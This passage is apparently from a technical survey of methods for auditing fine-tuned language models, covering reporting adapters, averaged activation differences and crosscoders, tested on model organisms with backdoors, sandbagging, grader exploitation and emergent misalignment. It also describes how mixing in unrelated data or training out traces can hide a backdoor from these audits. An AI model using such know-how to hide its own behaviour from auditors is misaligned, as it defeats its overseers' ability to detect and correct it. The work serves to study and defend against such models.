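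Neither reporting adapter could do the other's task. The scores were between 1.08 and 1.25, about the same as with no reporting adapter. So each had learned something much narrower than a general ability to describe weight updates. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small, uniform training sets.

They also trained a version to name the three secret digits instead of the topic. It got none right in 500 attempts, while random guessing would give an average of about 0.5 correct answers. They tentatively suggest that a model can report a hidden behaviour by starting to produce it, but would have to run its trigger detector backwards to report the trigger. A reporting adapter may therefore show an auditor what a backdoor does without revealing what sets it off.

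### A wider range of behaviours

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrowness with a bigger model and more varied training. Its main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and draw on 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories. The categories include backdoors, role-play as a harmful adviser, habits that appear in only 6% to 15% of a model's training examples, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly unless the prompt contains a password.

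They also added a second training stage to discourage invented reports. The reporting adapter first learns from 90% of the behaviours. It then writes reports on the other 10%, and a language model grades them from 1 to 10. The adapter is then trained to favour reports that score at least 7 over reports that score at least 2 points lower, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train on pairs of better and worse answers.

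On AuditBench, an investigating agent makes ten guesses about each model's hidden behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the reporting adapter as a tool, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best earlier tool that uses the model's internals.

Other tests used models quite unlike the training set:

- Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests in a cipher while behaving normally in plain text. From the reports, another language model drew up five guesses per model, and at least one was right 57.8% of the time. No report mentioned the cipher.
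- One model had learned dozens of habits that exploit flaws in an automatic grader. The reporting adapter brought out 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but never the underlying aim of pleasing the grader.
- Two models sandbagged in ways that a team of human investigators had failed to detect. With the reporting adapter, 33.0% of their answers claimed some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag.

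For one cipher model, for example, an auditor would have five guesses to work with. The correct guess was that the model complies uncritically with requests. Another was that it refuses harmful requests inconsistently. A third was that it plays down medical emergencies, a false claim that this reporting adapter often generates.

#### Where the reporting adapter's training shows through

When Shenoy and colleagues applied the reporting adapter to the unmodified base model, many of the behaviours it reported were made up, drawn from the adapter's training set. The sandbagging reports have a similar problem. They typically described a model that gets questions on some subject wrong unless the prompt includes a password. The training examples follow this format, but these two models don't behave this way. Shenoy and colleagues accept that they can't be sure the adapter detects sandbagging at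 all. It may respond to an incidental similarity in how the models were trained, and the team had no harmless 70B models for comparison.

The mix of training categories also affects how often the reports are correct. Adding the harmless role-play models to the training set cut correct reports on one group of AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that so many examples of helpful behaviour teach the adapter not to report harmful behaviour. The AuditBench models were the same in both cases, so the drop comes from what the reporting adapter learned to report.

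There is still good evidence that the reporting adapter draws on the fine-tuned model. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 reporting adapter on a single layer did 68.9% as well as a rank-16 adapter on every layer. Such a small adapter can't store much information about hundreds of behaviours, so most of the information was probably already in the fine-tuned model's activations. Shenoy and colleagues think the reporting adapter mainly extracts this information. They don't call this introspection in the strict sense, where a model has access to facts about itself that its training data doesn't imply.

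Training on more categories of behaviour increases the share of correct reports. On Qwen3-14B, the share for new behaviours from the training categories rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, it rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

#### Averaging adapters to get more training data

A reporting adapter can also memorise the models it is trained on. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained one on 520 of the Qwen3-14B models from Shenoy and colleagues' project. After about 300 steps, its training loss was below 0.01, and its performance on AuditBench had peaked and begun to fall.

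To remedy this, they average the updates of two training models, giving ½ΔWᵢ + ½ΔWⱼ, and have a language model combine the two descriptions into one. Averaging two adapters tends to produce a model with some of each behaviour, so the combined description is roughly true. The 520 models yielded 16,778 extra examples this way, with no further fine-tuning.

With 75% averaged models in the training mix, the share of correct reports on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%. That implies a rise from about 15% to about 20%, so most single reports are still wrong. The 59% above is higher because the agent had ten guesses and other tools. On the AuditBench models that earlier methods found hardest, the gain was only 0.36 points. Multiplying each update by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 did not raise the peak, which suggests that the gain comes from the new combinations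 of behaviour.

Scores on Goel and colleagues' hidden topics improved by at most 0.1 points on the five-point scale, but there was little room for improvement. On ordinary language tasks such as translation, the score for rank-16 adapters on Gemma 3 4B rose from 4.42 to 4.75. However, the descriptions of all 90 test tasks had already appeared in training, alongside adapters fitted to other data for the same tasks. The second result therefore measures recognition of known tasks, which a classifier with a list of labels might also achieve.

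### Recovering a whole document

In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover entire skill documents, a more ambitious target than a phrase or a sentence. A skill is a text, usually a few hundred to a few thousand words long, that tells a model how to handle one kind of task. Developers can compile it into an adapter to save space in the prompt, but the instructions are then no longer readable.

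The results depend heavily on how the document is compiled into the adapter. A recitation adapter is trained to print the document, so the text is in the weights. A behavioural adapter is trained to answer requests as the model would with the document in its prompt, and the document is never a training target. Reading a recitation adapter therefore means extracting the text, while reading a behavioural adapter means inferring the instructions from their effects. Swadha and colleagues note that behavioural adapters are more common in practice.

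The main comparison uses rank-8 adapters for Qwen3-8B, generated by a network that turns documents into adapters. In the version used for most of the tests, this network had learned to store the document's text. The updates for different skills look very similar, with an average cosine of 0.88. Subtracting their average leaves only 11.6% of the squared size, but the remainder is enough to tell them apart. A small network given the weights picked the right document from 237 candidates for all 37 test skills.

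To measure recovery, the researchers listed each original document's key instructions in advance and had a judge model look for them in the recovered text. Each instruction scores 1 if fully present and ½ if partly present, and coverage is the average score. A recovered text with three of ten instructions in full and two in part has 40% coverage.

| Method | Runs the adapter? | Coverage, right adapter | Coverage, wrong adapter |
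|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the closest training document | No | 26.9% | – |
| Writer with keywords and retrieved lines | No | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Soft-prompt writer | No | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Executing Writer, adapter and text | Yes | 43.7% | 1.3% |
| Executing Writer, adapter only | Yes | 38.7% | 1.5% |

The Executing Writer is a reporting adapter of rank 16, trained on about 11,000 skills to make the adapted model write out its document. One version also gets similar instructions from other documents and keywords inferred from the weights. The soft-prompt writer gets the same kind of text, plus a learned encoding of the adapter's weights as extra input vectors.

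Retrieval only returns an existing document from the training set, yet it beats every writer that doesn't run the adapter. Without this baseline, the soft-prompt writer's 22.7% could easily look like a success. Part of retrieval's score comes from near-copies in the training set. On the 30 skills without a near-copy, retrieval falls to 15.3%, while the Executing Writers still score 37% to 40%.

A second judge also scored the Executing Writers above retrieval, but its scores were different (about 60% against 35%), so the absolute figures are uncertain. The first judge also found that the original document didn't support 39% of what the Executing Writers wrote.

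The soft-prompt writer scores the same with another skill's adapter, so its encoding of the weights contributes nothing. Its 22.5% is still more than guesswork, because the writer with keywords and retrieved lines scores almost the same and drops to 1.6% when its text comes from the wrong adapter. The soft-prompt writer must therefore have kept the correct adapter's text when its encoding was swapped. A wrong-adapter control has to replace the adapter everywhere it enters the method, or the result will be hard to interpret.

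#### The adapter gap

Coverage is a rough measure of how much a reader takes from an adapter. Swadha and colleagues also use a finer one, the adapter gap:

G = (1/|s|) · E[ln p(s | right adapter) − ln p(s | wrong adapter)]

Here s is the true document, |s| is its length in tokens, and E is the average over skills and wrong adapters. The unit is nats per token, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. A reader that ignores the adapter has a gap of zero.

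For example, suppose the document is "Always run tests first" and each word is one token. A reader gives the words these probabilities:

| | Always | run | tests | first | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right adapter | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| No adapter | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Wrong adapter | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.005 |

The right adapter makes the text 16 times as likely as the wrong one does, so the gap is (ln 16)/4, or about 0.69 nats (one bit) per token, and four bits in all. "Always" adds nothing to the gap because the reader predicts it with any adapter. The gap relative to no adapter would be only (ln 4)/4, or about 0.35 nats per token, because a wrong adapter shifts probability to some other text. Reports of a gap should therefore state which comparison they use.

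The soft-prompt writer's gap was 0.001 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens that comes to only about one bit, whereas picking out one of the 11,000 training skills would take 13.4 bits. Keywords and retrieved lines gave a gap of 0.127 nats per token, or about 180 bits per 1,000 tokens. The Executing Writers' gap was about 3.6 nats per token, or over 5,000 bits per 1,000 tokens, but closer to 2,000 bits when compared with no adapter.

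The soft-prompt result is due more to that particular design than to any limit on reading weights. The losses given earlier for the Qwen3-Coder LoRAcle differ by 0.88 nats per token, although those losses are for short answers, not documents.

#### Adapters that never stored the text

Swadha and colleagues next used 41 skills from a public benchmark to compare recitation and behavioural adapters. The Executing Writers recovered 90% to 93% of the instructions in the prose when given rank-64 recitation adapters, but 1% to 2% when given behavioural adapters. The behavioural result is lower than the 8.3% they matched by accident when given another skill's adapter. The behavioural adapters had still learned a good deal, since even without any document in the prompt they gave the model 47% to 58% of the improvement that the original document gives.

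These writers had trained only on adapters made from documents, and most of those adapters stored the text. In a smaller experiment on Qwen3-4B, a writer trained instead on 45 behavioural adapters recovered 7.3% of the content of eight held-out skills, compared with 1.2% when given the wrong adapter. It soon memorised its training documents, and the documents it wrote were in the right general area but missed the specifics. Yet its adapter gap was large, at about 0.7 nats per token. A large gap therefore shows that a reader depends on the adapter, but not that its description is accurate.

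Goel and colleagues' hidden-topic adapters were behavioural in the same sense, and their reporting adapter identified the topics well. Swadha and colleagues confirmed this with the published reporting adapter, which named the topic in 11 of 12 cases after they reduced the adapter's strength. But it only had to recover a short phrase, and it was trained on thousands of adapters. With only 36 training adapters, Goel and colleagues' method scored 2.32 out of 5. More behavioural adapters might also help the document writer, though nobody has yet shown that they would be enough to recover detailed instructions.

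### When the reader can guess the answer

For behavioural adapters, Swadha and colleagues tried a reader that needs no training. An agent runs the base and adapted models on the same tasks, looks for differences in their behaviour, and writes a skill document from what it finds. The main test was ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating a mug and putting it on a shelf. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct won 25.4% of 134 new games by itself and 81.3% with an adapter trained on expert play.

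In the first set-up, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote the skill in a single session. It was scored on how often the base model, given its draft, chose the same action as the adapted model, and not on games won. With the finished skills, the base model won 58.1% of games on average, which is 58% of the adapter's gain from 25.4% to 81.3%. In the second set-up, a reward loop, Claude Sonnet 5.5 revised its drafts over up to five rounds based on how many practice games the base model won with them.

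| What the agent had to work from | One session | Reward loop |
|---|---|---|
| The right adapter | 58.1% | 65.3% |
| Another task's adapter | 52.1% | 66.0% |
| Ten expert games | 58.8% | 64.9% |
| No adapter | – | 67.3% |

The reward loop did about as well without the adapter (a difference of −2.0 points, 95% interval −7.6 to +3.8). In the single sessions, the right adapter scored 6 points higher than the wrong one, but sessions varied so much that this could be chance. The adapter had learned what any competent player does, and a capable language model can work most of that out by trying the game.

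A fluent, partly correct description may therefore come from what the reader already knew. Without the other rows, the 58% would look like strong evidence that the agent had read the adapter.

The skills were also inaccurate as descriptions. The adapted model won none of the 17 games that required two objects, while the base model won 35% of them with skills written from that adapter in the reward loop. A document can therefore be useful because it contains good advice that the adapter never learned. Even so, one skill from a single session raised Llama-3.1-8B, which can't load the Qwen adapter, from 5% to 55%.

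The right adapter made a clear difference when its behaviour was arbitrary. One adapter converts commands for Docker, a tool for running software in containers, into configuration files that follow fixed conventions. Skills written from this adapter produced an exactly correct file 21.2% of the time, while skills written from another task's adapter never did. On an invented task of sorting support tickets by an arbitrary rule, skills from the right adapter scored 87.3%, but a reader could still score 64.5% using skills from the wrong one.

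In the clearest test, Swadha and colleagues trained two more ALFWorld adapters on expert games with a pointless extra step, such as typing "inventory" just before the winning move. Agents studied these adapters in twelve sessions. Ten of the resulting skills included the correct rule, and no skill included the other adapter's rule. But the base model rarely managed to follow such a rule. Even when the researchers wrote the rule into the prompt, the model won while following it in only 3% of games for one adapter and 19% for the other. Scoring the skills by game results alone would therefore have made ten correct descriptions look like failures.

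## Averaging activation differences between the base and adapted model

The agents that studied the ALFWorld adapters could only use differences that appeared in the models' generated text, but hidden states can differ even when that text doesn't. The simplest way to use these hidden differences requires no training. It averages the difference between the base and adapted models' activations over random web text. The average often shows what the fine-tuning was about, even though the web text is unrelated to it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call this method the Activation Difference Lens in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

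Averaging activation differences needs no training data and uses only 50,000 tokens per model. Any more complicated method that uses the model's internals, including crosscoder variants such as Delta-Crosscoder, should therefore beat it.

### The procedure

1. Run both models on 10,000 ordinary texts. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the first five tokens of each text are enough.
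2. Take the activation difference at the middle layer and average it over the texts, separately for each of the five positions. This gives five vectors, δ̄₁ to δ̄₅.
3. Decode each vector into tokens with the logit lens and Patchscope.
4. Steer the fine-tuned model by adding αδ̄ to its hidden state at every token while it answers 20 ordinary prompts. Choose the largest α that still gives coherent text.

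A language model normalises its final hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector from an earlier layer, here the averaged difference δ̄, by computing softmax(W_U · norm(δ̄)). This is fast, but it leaves out any changes the remaining layers would make to the vector.

Patchscope passes the vector λδ̄ through the model's remaining layers. The prompt lists words, each repeated after an arrow ("man → man", "hello → hello"), and ends with a question mark. The researcher replaces the middle-layer hidden state at the question mark with λδ̄, and the model tends to continue the pattern by naming whatever the vector represents. Minder and colleagues use three such prompts and keep only tokens that rank fairly high in all of them. A language model picks the value of λ, from 30 options, that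 gives the most coherent set of tokens.

One model in the study had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Its Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although an arrow like those in the prompt received 95% of the probability. When the model was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply mentioned "cozy cat coffee".

If an adapter changes only layers after the middle one, the activation difference at the middle layer is exactly zero. Anyone with the adapter file can check which layers it changes and measure at a later layer. In tests on two small models, the decoded tokens were most relevant at the last layer, but steering worked best at the middle layer.

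### How much the lens helps an agent

Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as bad cake-baking tips, from synthetic documents. Six had emergent misalignment, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one was the cat lover. Most were LoRA fine-tunes, according to an appendix that doesn't identify which. When the researchers retrained nine of the false-fact organisms with full fine-tuning, the trace was slightly stronger, so it isn't specific to LoRA.

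An agent built on GPT-5 received the decoded tokens and the steered and unsteered answers, and had to describe the fine-tuning. It could also send a few prompts of its own to both models. A black-box agent received only the unsteered answers but could send up to 50 prompts. A second language model, which was given the correct description, graded each agent's description from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
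|---|---|---|
| Lens, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Lens, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Black-box, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues summarise this as more than twice the performance on the broad objective and over 30 times on specific details. The first figure is reliable, but the second has a very small denominator of 1%. That 1% presumably counts individual runs, since one organism out of 33 would already be 3%. With a weaker agent model, GPT-5 Chat, the lens agent reached a grade of 4 on 60% of organisms and the black-box agent on 6%, a ratio of ten.

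A grade of 2 is also easy to get, since for a false-fact organism it requires only the rough topic. A description of the cake model as tuned for "technical culinary instruction" earned a 3. The lens is therefore much better at revealing that an adapter is about baking than that its baking advice is wrong.

### Why the average carries information

Minder and colleagues think the cause is a kind of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, the model can lower its loss by always representing "cake", and it keeps doing so on unrelated text.

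To test this, they ran both models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden state with the base model's, but only along the direction of δ̄:

h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖²

For example, suppose δ̄ points along the first of two coordinates. If the base model's hidden state is (2, 1) and the fine-tuned model's is (5, 2), the result is (2, 2).

The researchers did this for three false-fact organisms in each of three small models. In all three models, the loss on the fine-tuning documents rose, so the shift helps predict them. On ordinary text, the loss fell in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, as one would expect from overfitting. In Gemma 3 1B it rose slightly, but no more than it did with control directions, each the difference between two of the base model's hidden states. The experiment measured only loss, not whether the models believe the false facts,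 so the direction may carry the topic without the facts.

Wang and colleagues found that some LoRA adapters directly produce a nearly constant shift, adding almost the same vector at every token. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* supports this with experiments that took the main direction of the activation differences from LoRA models. Adding that one vector reproduced the trained behaviour in every setting.

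But such a vector isn't always readable. Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to vectors from an adapter trained to make safe choices, and the top tokens included "cautious", words for "reduce" in several languages, and the seemingly unrelated "clarinet". For adapters trained on hidden functions or city locations, the top tokens made no apparent sense. Yet a vector extracted in the same way could reproduce part of what the function adapter had learned.

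A constant vector doesn't always capture the whole change either. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), constant vectors trained by reinforcement learning improved maths scores about as much as full fine-tuning in nearly all cases. Where they fell short, LoRA usually closed the gap. The remaining improvement depended on the input, so an average would hide how it varied.

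### Mixing in unrelated data

If uniform training data causes the shift, more varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding just 4,000 web texts weakened the trace substantially, and with 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2.

This sometimes weakened the trained behaviour. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first 4,000 texts reduced the trace to the baseline level, but they also reduced the model's belief in the false facts. Belief fell much less in Qwen and Gemma as the trace faded. An adapter can therefore keep most of what it learned while the lens shows little, so a blank result is weak evidence that the adapter learned nothing unusual.

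Mixing worked less well on emergent misalignment. Adding unrelated chats to the harmful advice weakened the trace, but the lens agent still did better than the black-box agent with 50 prompts. The models also remained misaligned.

Broad fine-tuning leaves little trace in the activation differences. Minder and colleagues compared three models before and after chat training and found no clear trace. They also tested a more realistic kind of specialisation, using three vision-language models adapted to food, biomedical or satellite images, and found only a faint trace. The lens agent still beat the black-box agent on these models, but only when the lens agent couldn't send any prompts. When it could, it often noted the right answer from the lens, then got distracted describing imaginary images to models that had received none.

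However, a narrow trace can still be detected when the difference includes a lot of other training. For five false facts in two models, the agent did about as well when the comparison was with the model from before chat training, which added all of the chat training to the difference. An auditor with the wrong version of the base model may therefore still get a useful result.

### What an average misses

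Suppose the activation difference along some direction varies between texts with a standard deviation of 2, for reasons unrelated to the behaviour of interest. Averaging over 10,000 texts reduces the standard deviation of this noise to 2/√10,000 = 0.02. The table shows what four different adapters would add to the average.

| What the adapter adds along the direction | Share of texts | Contribution to the average |
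|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All | 0.5 |
| 20, when a rare trigger is present | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 20, when a common topic comes up | 1 in 100 | 0.2 |
| +4 on some texts, −4 on others | Half each | 0 |

The constant shift is a quarter the size of the noise on any one text, but it is clearly visible in the average. The rare trigger's effect is ten times the noise on the one text that contains it, yet it can't be seen in the average. The common topic would show up if it appears within the first five tokens, since later words can't affect earlier hidden states. The last adapter changes the activations on every text, but its effects cancel out in the average.

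However, a behaviour that appears only with a trigger doesn't always need a change that depends on the trigger, as the fixed-vector backdoor of Wang and colleagues shows. Training on a backdoor can also slightly shift activations on ordinary text as a side effect.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) measured how much averaging depends on that side effect. They fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have several backdoors. One made the model bring up whales in 94% of its answers when a trigger was present and in none when it was absent, but training still raised the probability of whale words on ordinary text. They also trained a second version of each backdoor to leave no such trace. They then ranked about 72,600 words by how strongly each method pointed to them, with 1 as the best rank.

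| Method | "Hate" backdoor | "Hate", trace removed | Whale backdoor | Whale, trace removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, logit lens | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Average difference, J++-lens | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The J++-lens addresses the logit lens's main weakness by first multiplying the vector by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer would alter the final hidden state. This helped a lot with whales, but not once the trace was gone. Diff Mining counts how often fine-tuning raises each token's score on ordinary text, without using hidden states. On these two backdoors, it beat the average difference and required less access, so it belongs next to the Activation Difference Lens as a baseline.

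These ranks combine most of the model's layers. In the best layer, applying the logit lens to the average difference ranked the target word first for both ordinary backdoors, but an auditor wouldn't know which layer to trust. The last row decodes the top singular vectors of the weight difference, which don't depend on any text. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that averaging still revealed some backdoors that this method missed. None of the methods they tested withstood every attempt at evasion.

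Training a sparse autoencoder on the individual differences, as in *SAE on activation differences*, can keep information that averaging discards. Another option is to examine inputs one at a time. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to match the suspect model's activations on harmless text, then looks for inputs where the two still differ. This method ranks inputs but does not describe the trigger, so an auditor has to include the trigger among the inputs. It also fails if the behaviour appears on ordinary text, because the reference model then learns it too, whereas averaging works best in that case.

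## Crosscoders: tracking features across layers and model versions

A crosscoder splits the hidden states of both models into many latents, whereas averaging combines everything an adapter changes into one vector per token position. It shows how strongly each latent is represented in each model, so researchers can look for latents that only the fine-tuned model uses. However, the original version often labels a latent as new to the fine-tuned model even when the base model also has it. A narrow adapter also changes the hidden state so little that an ordinary crosscoder may have no latent for the change.

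### One latent in many layers

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues designed crosscoders partly to avoid finding the same feature again in each layer (*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, 2024). If a concept enters the hidden state at layer 5 and stays until layer 20, separate sparse autoencoders for each layer could find it 16 times. A crosscoder can represent it with a single latent that has its own decoder direction in each layer.

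Let aₗ(x) be the hidden state at layer l for token x. The crosscoder computes one list of latent activations from all the layers, then reconstructs each layer from that list:

f(x) = ReLU(Σₗ Eₗ aₗ(x) + b)

âₗ(x) = Dₗ f(x) + cₗ

Eₗ and Dₗ are the encoder and decoder matrices for layer l, b and cₗ are fixed offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises

Σₗ ‖aₗ(x) − âₗ(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) Σₗ ‖dₗᵢ‖

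where dₗᵢ is latent i's decoder direction in layer l. The second term is an L1 penalty, which grows with each latent's activation and with the total length of its decoders.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much compute as the autoencoders to reach the same loss.

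Most latents were strongest in one layer and faded gradually on either side. Their directions also drifted from layer to layer, even where the latents stayed strong. A direction found at layer 10 of an adapted model may therefore be the wrong one to steer with at layer 30. The crosscoder can still track the concept because it identifies a latent by when it is active and lets its direction differ between layers. The crosscoder doesn't show which layer produced the concept, because a gradual rise could mean that several layers build it together or that one layer creates it and later ones amplify it.

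### One latent in two models

The same equations work if the two hidden states come from two models instead of two layers. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) extends this to many snapshots of one model during pre-training. For a base model and its fine-tuned version, both reading the same text, the reconstructions at one layer are

ĥ_base(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ_base + c_base

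ĥ_ft(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ_ft + c_ft

The activation fⱼ(x) is the same in both lines, and only the decoders and offsets differ. If a concept exists only in the fine-tuned model, its latent has nothing to reconstruct in the base model, so its base decoder should shrink to zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

Rⱼ = ‖dⱼ_ft‖ / (‖dⱼ_ft‖ + ‖dⱼ_base‖)

| Decoder length, base model | Decoder length, fine-tuned model | Relative decoder norm | Usual label |
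|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | Shared |
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | In both, stronger after fine-tuning |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Fine-tuned only |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Base only |

The penalty helps to produce these groups because it adds the lengths of a latent's two decoders. This pushes small decoders to zero much harder than penalizing the length of both decoders joined into one vector would. Suppose a latent has decoder lengths of 1 and 0.1. Cutting the 0.1 to zero lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1, but it lowers the length of the joined vector only from 1.005 to 1.

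Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model using a crosscoder with a million latents. The latents' relative decoder norms fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 latents specific to each model. Some of these model-specific latents had sensible meanings, but most weren't immediately interpretable.

The measure also ignores direction. A few thousand of the shared latents had base and fine-tuned decoders that pointed in nearly unrelated or even opposite directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways. Someone who looked only at latents with a relative decoder norm near 1 would miss these latents.

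### Latents that only look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), several of whom later developed the Activation Difference Lens, investigated why so many model-specific latents made no sense. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, they identified two ways the L1 penalty can give a concept a relative decoder norm of 1 even though both models have it.

**Complete shrinkage** affects concepts that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the fine-tuned model's hidden state and 0.7 to the base model's, and λ is 1.4. If the crosscoder reproduces a vector of length s with length u, the loss for that vector is (s − u)² + λu. This is lowest at u = s − λ/2, or at u = 0 if s − λ/2 is negative. The crosscoder therefore reproduces a length of 0.3 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the base model. The relative decoder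 norm is then 1, whereas the true lengths would give 0.59.

**Latent decoupling** splits one concept into two latents. Suppose both models represent refusal by the same direction of length 1, with an activation of 2. One shared latent has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, leaving out the factor λ. A base-only latent and a fine-tuned-only latent, both active at 2, together have a penalty of 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4. The reconstruction is also identical, so the loss is the same whether the crosscoder represents refusal with one shared latent or two separate ones.

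Decoupling can even reduce the number of latents the dictionary needs. If the two models refuse many of the same requests but each also refuses some that the other answers, an accurate description needs three latents, one for the shared refusals and one for each model's own. The crosscoder can reach the same loss with two latents, one per model, each covering all of that model's refusals.

#### Latent scaling

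To find the false cases, Minder and colleagues take a latent's fine-tuned decoder and ask how much of it is present in each model when the latent is active. For model m, they find the multiplier β that brings β fⱼ(x) dⱼ_ft as close as possible to the real hidden states, which has an exact solution:

βₘ = Σₓ fⱼ(x) (dⱼ_ft · hₘ(x)) / (‖dⱼ_ft‖² Σₓ fⱼ(x)²)

The ratio ν = β_base/β_ft is near 0 for a latent that is truly specific to the fine-tuned model and near 1 for a shared one. It is 0.7 in the shrinkage example, which is the true ratio of the two lengths, and 1 in the decoupling example.

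To identify the cause, one can fit the same multiplier separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's hidden state and to the reconstruction error. After complete shrinkage, the concept appears in the error, whereas after decoupling it appears in the reconstruction because another latent has supplied it.

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version. They also trained one that uses BatchTopK, a different way of keeping most latents inactive. The table includes four more model pairs they tested. In the table, a latent is considered false if its ν is above 0.6.

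| Models compared | L1: labelled fine-tuned only | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled fine-tuned only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, chat and medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning and further reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

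Minder and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.9, but they divide by the larger of the two decoder norms instead of their sum. Their cut-off corresponds to a relative decoder norm of about 0.83 on the scale used here.

#### Why BatchTopK helps

For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values of fⱼ(x)(‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_ft‖) and sets the rest to zero. Nothing penalises the decoder lengths, so an active latent can reproduce the weaker version of its concept in the base model without penalty, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because a split pair takes up two of the n × k places instead of the one a shared latent needs.

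BatchTopK removed false latents and also found more genuine ones. Among the 3,176 Gemma latents with the highest relative decoder norms, it had 301 with ν below 0.2, compared with 13 for L1. Many of its latents were also easy to interpret. One activated strongly on the false statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, but not when the statement put it in Paris. Another responded more to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?". When Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with a latent for harmful requests, the model at first refused to explain how to make cheese.

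About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. These latents may therefore never appear in a crosscoder trained on a chat adapter unless the training text follows the format the adapter's developers used.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents matter for behaviour. They added selected latents' contributions to the base model's hidden state, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. Of the top 3,176 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half with the highest relative decoder norms reduced this divergence by 50% over the first few tokens of a reply, and the other half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-ranked half did no better than the lower-ranked half.

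With all their latents, the two crosscoders closed almost the same share of the gap, 59% over whole replies. BatchTopK therefore sorts latents into shared and model-specific better, but doesn't capture more of the change. Even when a latent is sorted correctly, Minder and colleagues can't tell whether fine-tuning created its concept or made an old one active in new places.

### Why a narrow adapter is a hard case

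The models in the last two rows of the table are the closest to a typical adapter, since both had further training in a specialised area. BatchTopK removed the false latents in these models, but no labelled latents remained. The medical training likely changed something in the model, so the crosscoder probably had few latents for those changes.

This happens because of the reconstruction loss, which is summed over both models and averaged over tokens. Suppose a concept that both models share occurs at 1 token in 100, and leaving it out adds 20 to the squared error in each model. A latent for it lowers the average loss by 2 × 20/100 = 0.4. Suppose also that an adapter's behaviour appears at 1 token in 1,000, and leaving it out adds 50 to the squared error in the adapted model only. A latent for it lowers the average loss by 50/1,000 = 0.05, an eighth as much. If the dictionary has room for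 only one, training will produce the latent for the shared concept.

Measurements on a real adapter suggest that the imbalance can be large. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) examined a rank-32 adapter on every attention and MLP matrix of SmolLM2-360M, a small language model. The difference between the adapted and base models was 0.6% of the activation variance at layer 14 and 5.3% at layer 26.

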